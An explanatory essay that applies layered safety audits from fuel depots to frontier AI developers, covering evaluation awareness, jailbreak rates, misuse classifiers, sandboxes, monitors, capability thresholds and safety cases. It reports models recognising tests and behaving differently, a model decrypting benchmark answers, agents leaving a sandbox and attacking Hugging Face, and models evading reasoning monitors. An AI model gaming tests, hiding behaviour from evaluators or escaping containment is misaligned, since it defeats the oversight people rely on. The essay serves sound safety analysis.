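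A common-mode error is a single cause that defeats the whole system. For example, a guard may help thieves, and he knows how to get past the other guards. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being someone who would do this, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance.

Another reason is social shirking. A guard who knows that four others are watching the same fence may watch it less carefully. The last reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. For example, a depot manager with three layers of audit might agree to fill his tanks faster or higher.

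In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas by adding guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, and common-mode error was one of the problems that appeared. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about guards, and adding guards at a real site may have a different effect if those assumptions are wrong.

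Unlike a guard, an auditor who only reads test records can't easily let a thief in. But an auditor who tests equipment can damage it or leave it switched off, as technicians sometimes do during their own yearly tests, so adding more physical tests carries some risk.

Shirking seems more common among auditors, but by itself it has to be severe to make three tiers miss more defects than one. Three independent tiers that each miss 46% of defects do as well as a single careful tier that misses 10%.

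That calculation leaves out time, which makes shirking more dangerous. A technician tests the trip every year, but an outside auditor may come only every three. If the technician does a careless test because the auditor will look at it anyway, the trip may stay broken for two or three years. Relying on the other tiers is therefore most dangerous for the tier that visits most often. One remedy is for later reviewers to report what earlier ones missed, so the technician knows somebody will notice a careless test.

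Sagan's argument also applies mainly to checkers who repeat the same kind of check. The usual reply is that checks with different designs keep most of their value because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. If three tiers have read a depot's test records, a fourth could put real liquid on the sensor and watch the valve. A false record can't change the result of that test, and a technician who writes one can't be sure it will go unnoticed.

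A fourth tier helps much more if it doesn't share the other tiers' common cause of failure. If three tiers together miss 1 defect in 93, adding a fourth that shares the common cause reduces this to 1 in 99. If the fourth also misses 10% of defects but for unrelated reasons, the figure becomes about 1 in 930. The benefit in practice will be somewhere in between, because no real check is completely unrelated to the others and some defects are hard for any check to find.

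### When another tier isn't worth its cost

If a company's depots develop 200 serious hidden defects a year, three tiers that share a tenth of their misses will overlook about two. A fourth tier with the same shared cause would find one more defect roughly every seven and a half years, while one with unrelated weaknesses would find almost two more every year. At the same price, the company should buy the tier with unrelated weaknesses. The other is probably worth buying only if a single missed defect is likely to lead to a catastrophe.

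The company may have a bigger problem with repairing defects than with finding them. If it properly repairs only 80% of those it finds, about 40 of the 200 remain each year even though its auditors found nearly all of them. Raising that share to 90% would remove about 20 more defects a year, ten times as many as the best possible fourth tier would. At Texas City, reviewers had repeatedly reported the same weaknesses, and BP needed to spend money on repairs more than it needed another report.

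Extra audits take time from the people who do the repairs. If each audit takes a week of the maintenance manager's time, a fourth leaves him one week less to replace worn parts. A site whose own staff keep no reliable records would probably do better to fix that before adding audits, since every later reviewer depends on those records.

Another tier can be worth paying for even when it finds nothing new, if its report goes to someone with more power. A site manager can leave a fault unrepaired for years after a specialist reports it, but that is harder if an outside auditor reports the same fault to a regulator who can shut the site.

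## How the hazards of frontier AI differ from those of a plant

Layered checks work at a fuel depot partly because petrol and steel are predictable. Engineers know how petrol can hurt people, and a valve closes the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. Anyone applying the same checks to frontier AI developers has to ask which of these assumptions still hold.

| Assumption | At a fuel depot | At a frontier AI developer |
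|---|---|---|
| Engineers can list the hazards in advance | Petrol can spill, burn or explode | Developers find out what a model can do after training it |
| The system changes slowly between audits | The same tanks stand for decades | New models appear every few months |
| The system doesn't react to tests | Valves can't detect an auditor | Models can often tell tests from real use |
| Past failures give usable rates | Companies count failures of similar parts | Each model is new, and its attackers adapt |
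| The hazard has a boundary and a safe shutdown | Staff can stop the pumps | Nobody can recall a copied model |
| Checkers fail differently from what they check | People check valves | AI models help to check AI models |

### Finding the hazards after training

A team doing a hazard and operability study can ask what happens if too much petrol flows into a tank, because it knows what is in the pipe. AI developers, by contrast, often train a model on an enormous amount of data and then run tests to find out what it can do.

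Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its tests, shows this order. Anthropic decided from its test results to treat the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. This was partly because Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of the higher category.

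Developers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before a technician starts work on it. A developer whose customers might build either robot, or a chatbot, tends to list dangerous capabilities instead, such as the ability to automate a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues, who are safety engineers, point out that these are not hazards in their sense of the word, because a capability such as acting without supervision can be harmful, harmless or useful depending on where it is used.

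Older industries don't list all their hazards either. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute the failures of modern aircraft to wrong or incomplete safety requirements, and none to engineers failing to follow the specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, because the design did not account for the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

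Nuclear engineers prepare for hazards they can't list by choosing a few worst cases that the plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami. These cases, called design basis events, also cover smaller events that nobody wrote down. An AI developer could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous ability its tests have missed, and protect it accordingly. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Opus 5.5 when it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

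The method depends on choosing the right worst case, and designers can get this wrong even when they know the type of hazard. The tsunami that struck Fukushima in 2011 was much higher than the one its designers had planned for. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that for AI it may be hard to find a set of events that covers enough of the possibilities.

### Nine doublings between audits

American chemical plants must check their compliance at least every three years. That interval is tolerable because plants change little between checks. Even at the Buncefield fuel depot, fuel traffic took almost four decades to quadruple.

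One rough measure of progress in AI is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that length doubles every four months. Three years then contain nine doublings:

2⁹ = 512

If the length of the tasks that the best model can do doubles every four months, it grows fourfold in eight months and 512-fold in three years. With audits three years apart, the best model might do a one-hour task at the first audit and a 512-hour task, about three months of full-time work, at the next. Auditors would have to come every four months to see no more than one doubling between visits.

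The danger need not grow at the same rate as capability. A model that can do twice as much office work may be no more dangerous, while a small improvement could let a model carry out a whole cyberattack instead of most of one. Capability may also start to double more slowly. But the models change quickly. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic alone introduced Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

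Outside testers have little time with each model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested the capabilities of Opus 5.5 over ten business days. It focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

An AI developer could require a review for every new model, or whenever test results jump, instead of scheduling audits by the calendar. American regulators do something similar with aircraft software, which they certify only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane, so approval for one aeroplane doesn't carry over to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tools from an American defence research programme that automatically feed new test results into a safety case. Some of those tools are still immature, and McDermid and colleagues note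 that safety engineers are already struggling to keep up with AI vision in self-driving cars.

An AI developer's organization probably changes more slowly than its models. Its practices, such as who can delay a release, whether staff record exceptions to the rules and whether anyone follows up findings, could stay the same for years. Auditors might examine these practices once a year while a smaller team tests each new model. The danger is that a procedure designed for a weak model passes its audit and stays in use for a much stronger one.

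### Evaluation awareness

People at a depot sometimes tidy up before an audit, but the equipment doesn't behave differently because of it. An AI model may recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

If it behaves better, the tests understate the danger. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks. It recognises nine out of ten tests and never does any harm in those. The testers will see:

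measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

They will report 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too low, and running more tests would only make that wrong estimate more precise. The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks a scenario is simulated may do things it wouldn't do if it thought the consequences were real.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. They asked each model whether each transcript came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to bring out that model's ability, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers.

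The study reports each model's result as the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, was already several versions old when the study came out.

This shows what models can do when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's usual traffic, and a model could also have answered dishonestly.

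In another part of the study, six models made the opposite mistake, labeling real coding sessions as tests about half the time. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore behave well in much of its real work, but a developer could hardly rely on that.

There is less evidence on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects", but thought the trend was worth watching. In June, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and said the model did not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic also found in June that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

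Later figures come from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI judge scores transcripts using readings of the model's internal state. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2 (cheema, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers can't tell from such a score whether to trust the other test results a little less or a lot less.

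Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, tried to measure an effect of this kind. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the model thought was asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when they thought the person worked at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the behaviour is harder to spot.

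A model can also exploit a test it recognises. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Some machines behaved differently under test before AI models did. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers had exposed the difference by fitting instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to study real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced, because such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen.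 That limitation matters more for AI than for cars, because a model's first real cyberattack could do far more harm than a car polluting during a road test.

Testers could also interfere with the model's evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and the model's behaviour on safety-related tasks changed. Running a test with and without those signals would give at least a rough measure of the effect, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have.

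### Rates without a record

A company with many overfill trips can count how often they fail and use the count to predict failures over the next decade, because next year's trips will be much like this year's. A developer's newest model has no operating history, and any failures last year came from a different model.

The Opus 5.5 system card calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and gives no number for it in its summary. A layer of protection analysis multiplies numerical estimates, so it could not use this rating.

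The available figures are often poor by industrial standards. McDermid and colleagues compare targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations with tests in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. They don't conclude that the models are unsafe, since the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do and who is using it.

These figures also mean something different from the failure rate of a valve. The depot's gauge sticks at random about once in two years, and the trip then gets one chance to work. An attacker can try again immediately. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 22 succeeds is:

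1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

In practice attackers learn from their failures, so the real chance may be higher, unless the developer notices and blocks them.

The first commercial reactors had no accident record either. Their designers planned for worst cases. The first large American government study to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate how often a core might melt came in 1975. Security engineers usually can't predict how often an attack will come, so they define the strongest attacker they intend to stop and design against that attacker.

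Aviation software may be the best example. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flying hours (about 114,000 years), a rate nobody can establish by testing alone. The industry relies on disciplined development, code reviews, automated analysis and extensive testing. These methods have worked, though Bloomfield and Rushby call them slow and expensive.

An AI developer can adopt aviation's assurance practices more easily than it can achieve the same confidence in safety, because aviation engineers understand how their code works, while nobody yet understands in detail how a large model produces its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a model from the outside, such as by red teaming (having experts attack it to find its weaknesses), gives very low confidence.

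They recommend basing safety cases on arguments about design where possible. A civilian reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb, for example, because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is a stronger argument than any estimate of how unlikely an explosion is. They also want people who write safety cases to record every serious doubt, then either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. An AI developer could do this even without known failure rates.

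Some failure data is starting to accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's alignment tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents. But even good data won't settle how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Governments commonly decide what risk is acceptable in those four industries, while AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

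### Boundaries and shutdown

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot ended after five days. The hazard was confined to one known site, which held a limited amount of petrol.

A frontier model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with access can copy them like other computer files. A thief with a copy and enough computing power can run the model anywhere. Theft is a common-cause failure because it defeats the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans all at once. McDermid and colleagues compare it to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines together. They note that Google DeepMind's safety framework has security controls aimed at preventing this kind of theft.

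A model can also cause harm before its release. An inspector can visit a new petrol tank before anyone fills it, but a developer's staff may already be using a model for their own work when outside testers first see it. METR asked, among other questions about Opus 5.5, whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. An audit at public release would come too late to prevent harm from internal deployment, or from a developer's own testing, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

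Industrial hazards can also spread beyond the site. The cloud from the plant near Seveso drifted over neighbouring towns, and nuclear material can be stolen. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down because they still needed cooling and lost it. A developer whose model runs only on computers it controls can probably switch it off faster than a refinery can shut down.

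The theft of a model is harder to deal with than the theft of a physical object such as uranium, because copying a model leaves no gap in an inventory and the developer may not notice it.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to ask which losses a system can recover from and which, such as the leak of a secret, it can't. They would ask the same about decisions. A developer can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Publishing the weights therefore needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

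### AI models as checkers

A technician who tests a valve may be tired or careless, but she doesn't share the valve's weaknesses, such as corrosion. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit that runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and AI models help to judge the results. Those AI models may have the same weaknesses as the model they are testing.

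McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Using another company's model may not solve this. When Li and colleagues had models from three companies judge real coding sessions, all of them tended to rate sessions with Claude models as more like real use than sessions with other models. Every session was real, so the judges shared a bias. The experiment tested how they recognise real use, and they may agree less about whether an action is harmful.

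Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine a developer using ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. With the small overlap assumed earlier for tiers of audit, they would all fail together about 1 time in 100.

Dung and Mai then compared seven real or proposed techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. In one, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the higher-rated ones. In another, an AI does the rating according to written rules. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai think all three could fail in the same five situations:

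- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A developer that uses all three therefore has less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two others. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They judge that each technique makes up for most of the other's weaknesses, but that both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't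 carry over. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable model.

They call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measurements. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail against different deceptive models. The analysis also leaves out testing and monitoring, which are closer to what an auditor does.

Human checkers share weaknesses too. The three groups in the depot's assurance map, for example, all read the same test records. AI checkers have a large advantage in coverage. An auditor who reads 60 of 2,000 records can easily miss a rare fault, while an AI model can read all 2,000. Developers would be unwise to give up that coverage just because the checker is imperfect.

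Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting a system that nobody fully understands with a simpler one that somebody does, which they call a guard. A reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity to tell whether the core is within safe limits. For an AI model that can use a computer, a guard might be a short program that blocks connections to any machine not on an approved list, regardless of any justification in the model's output. Such a program has little in common with a neural network, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But it couldn't tell whether a piece of biology advice is dangerous. That takes a checker that understands biology, and at the scale of millions of conversations the checker will usually be another AI model.

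## Operational controls at AI developers and how they are tested

An AI developer's controls can include a model that screens biology questions and a short program that blocks network connections. These serve much the same purpose as the alarm and the overfill trip at a fuel depot. In the first tier, the developer's own staff must keep the controls switched on, test them and repair them.

### The main controls

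Developers need controls against people who misuse a model, people who steal it, and harmful conduct by the model itself.

| Hazard | Control | What it does | What a proof test could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Whether each new version still declines them |
| Misuse | Input and output classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Whether they stop a planted request on every route to the model |
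| Misuse | Account vetting | Limits who can use the riskiest abilities | Whether a tester with false papers gets an account |
| Theft | Weight security | Stops people copying the model's weights | Whether hired attackers can copy a dummy file |
| Model's conduct | Permissions | Limit the files, accounts and tools the model can use | Whether an action outside the limits fails |
| Model's conduct | Sandbox | Keeps the model's work on isolated computers | Whether a strong model told to get out can do so |
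| Model's conduct | Activity monitoring | Alerts staff to unauthorised actions | Whether staff respond to a staged alert in time |

A classifier here is an AI model that sorts text into categories, such as biology homework and help with a weapon. The text alone isn't always enough to judge a request. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes Anthropic blocking a request for help with a grant application to study how a mosquito-borne virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The work could have led to better vaccines, but Anthropic was more suspicious partly because a military research institute was to carry it out. Account vetting can establish that kind of fact. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life-science model.

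According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that the model behaves as intended. The model's own good behaviour matters more after release, when the model has broader access.

### A performance standard for a misuse classifier

A developer could write a performance standard, like the one for the overfill trip, for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. The standard might require the classifier to stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests before the user sees an answer, refuse at most 1 in 2,000 harmless requests, and cover every way of accessing the model.

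The limit on refusals of harmless requests affects safety as well as customer satisfaction. Suppose 10 million requests arrive in a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that wrongly refuses 1 in 2,000 harmless requests will refuse about 5,000 of them, and staff reviewing the refusals will have to find the ten dangerous requests among those 5,000 harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of a two-stage classifier system for both wrongful refusals and missed attacks. Researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it added 3.5% to the computing cost. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

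Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and alert logging, so staff could not see from the logs that anything was missing. The gap covered about 50,000 contractors and almost 133 million exchanges.

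Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, reread all of them. Of the 1,197 it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, 378 from red-team exercises and 62 from other sources. People then read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-team transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, partly because it now thought that similar undiscovered faults were more likely.

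A proof test that sent dangerous requests straight to the classifier would have missed this fault. To find it, staff would have had to send a test request through the contractors' platform and check that the system blocked it and that the alert reached a person. The request could be harmless, like the file that antivirus companies agreed their scanners would treat as a virus so that customers can check that a scanner is running. A daily test of this kind would have limited the fault to about a day.

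### What a clean test result proves

A planted marker shows that the classifier is on, but not that it recognises a dangerous request it hasn't seen before. For that, testers need many different dangerous requests. Suppose they send *n* of them and the classifier stops every one. As with the auditor's sample of test records, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is close to:

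95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier passes n tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) They need 300 tests without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to support a rate below 0.01%. If a thousand dangerous requests arrived every day, a classifier that failed 0.01% of the time would let one through every ten days. To support a rate of one a year, testers would need about 1.1 million tests without a failure.

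The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 requests and use software to reword each one 300 ways, but the classifier treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the 30,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3%.

The test requests also have to be representative, and attackers make that almost impossible. Attackers change a request until a version gets through, then reuse it or pass it on. From then on, the failure rate that matters is the rate for that request, which may be close to 100% however many other tests the classifier passed. The bound on the failure rate remains valid for the kind of request the testers sent, so it is useful mainly for showing that old attacks no longer work.

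The refusal rate of 1 in 2,000 reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is better evidence than the figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, because ordinary users aren't trying to get refused. Last month's traffic is therefore a good guide to next month's.

For attackers, effort is a better measure than the number of attempts. One discovery in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 370 hours. That is about nine weeks of full-time work for one person, but a team of 20 with the same skill could do it in two or three days.

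*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, but testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 this chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, where entrants were trying to win, but a determined attacker could still devise a new one.

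Testing has limits even without attackers. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, published *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then roughly:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

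After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, which is roughly what aviation regulators want, testers would first have to observe a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone can't support such claims, so either the confidence has to come from other evidence, or designers have to build a system that doesn't need such a reliable program.

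AI developers have the advantage of being able to run many copies of a model at once. Ten thousand copies running continuously would accumulate a billion hours in about eleven years. But the developer will have replaced the model many times by then, and if the model recognises tests, those hours would not represent its behaviour in normal use.

### Testing sandboxes and monitors

In August 2026, OpenAI published something close to a performance standard for its monitoring. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes it, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they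 cannot. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

The depot can work out its response time from how fast the tank fills, but it is hard to know beforehand how quickly an AI model could do serious harm. OpenAI tested its new system by replaying the records of the July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had previously replayed a set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, and judged everything the new monitor missed to be low in severity.

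A replay is a useful test, but its designers already know what the monitor has to catch. A real incident in September is better evidence, though it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI tests its sandboxes by telling teams of its strongest models to break out of them, as it describes in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They found weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about, and it fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October. This seems a sensible way to test a sandbox that has to hold models of similar ability. A model that hid its abilities during the exercise would make the sandbox look stronger than it is, so people and other companies' models should try as well. (Outside reviewers have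 found further weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.)

Controls can also weaken without anyone changing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the new model and a sister model resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and adjusted which requests they refuse. A faster pipeline weakens the controls at the depot in the same way. A developer therefore has to repeat its proof tests for every new model.

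### Capability thresholds

A depot must improve its controls before it exceeds an operating limit, such as a maximum filling rate. AI developers use capability thresholds in a similar way. Each threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and a model that can do it needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the High one for biological and chemical weapons. It released the model in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models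 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

A developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, so it needs a margin between its warning threshold and the dangerous level, like the gap between the depot's final alarm and the top of the tank. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months and the safeguards took two months to build, the warning threshold would have to be at about 70% of the dangerous level (2 to the power −0.5). Nobody can yet measure an ability that precisely, so developers sometimes act on suspicion instead. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It began applying its strictest security rules to Astra and its stricter monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI said that many workloads had to stay paused until it had upgraded the systems they ran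 on.

A company can also change its own thresholds, whereas the depot's manager cannot change the level at which a petrol tank overflows. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as people learn more about the hazard, but the company that sets it also wants to release the model.

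### Listing scenarios with STPA

Thresholds cover only the dangers someone has identified. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He suggests systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed after her work on software failures.

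A hazard and operability study follows the pipes, while STPA analysts look at the instructions that people and programs give each other, because a system can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended. They work in four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
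3. They ask how each instruction could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

The instruction to pause a training run could be unsafe if nobody gives it when it is needed, if it does harm in that situation (perhaps by erasing records that investigators need), if it comes too late, or if somebody lifts the pause too soon.

In the fourth step, the analysts might find several reasons why a pause comes too late. The engineer on call may be asleep, or may have seen 40 false alarms that week. Or the engineer may know that a pause will delay the run by days, and keep looking for evidence that the alert is false. The classifier has worked in all these cases, so testing it would not reveal these problems. The remedies would be a second person on call, fewer false alarms, or a pause that starts automatically when nobody answers.

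Mylius cites a pilot study in which two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Such claims are easier to make in hindsight, and the study concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, and it covers the system around a model much better than the model's internal workings. It still seems to take little enough effort for developers to try it.

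### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is meant to explain why a model is safe enough, which a list of scenarios and a set of test results don't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. Its illustrative objective is that the model has at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

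No amount of testing could directly show that a model won't cause serious harm, so a safety case has to rely mostly on argument. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it isn't capable of causing such harm. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities harmfully. Buhl and colleagues say that following a safety framework isn't enough, because the safety case must also explain why the framework's thresholds are set at the right level.

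Anthropic's August report has some of this structure. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, some with supporting claims, and the wording reflects Anthropic's confidence in them. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to detect severe, pervasive misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Readers can challenge a particular claim, which is harder with a general assurance that the model is safe.

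Safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. Aviation engineers can cite decisions they made throughout an aircraft's design as evidence that it is safe, in addition to test flights without a crash. An AI safety case would similarly have to cover the choice of training data, the training methods and the use of the model after release.

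They also criticise the hazard analysis. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, which makes it unclear when a known problem like a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument for why those tests are enough. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that such cases judge a model's abilities apart from the setting in which people will use it. Habli co-wrote both papers, so the two criticisms aren't independent.

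The complaint about timing seems the strongest, since the attack on Hugging Face came from internal testing. The complaint about setting is harder to act on for a general-purpose model. Both papers also recommend safety cases, although the evidence that they work is weak in every industry, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. The Nimrod's safety case was long and worthless. Some AI researchers worry that writing an argument for safety will encourage developers to look for reassurance, and would prefer them just to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly done safety case.

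### OpenAI's position on training runs

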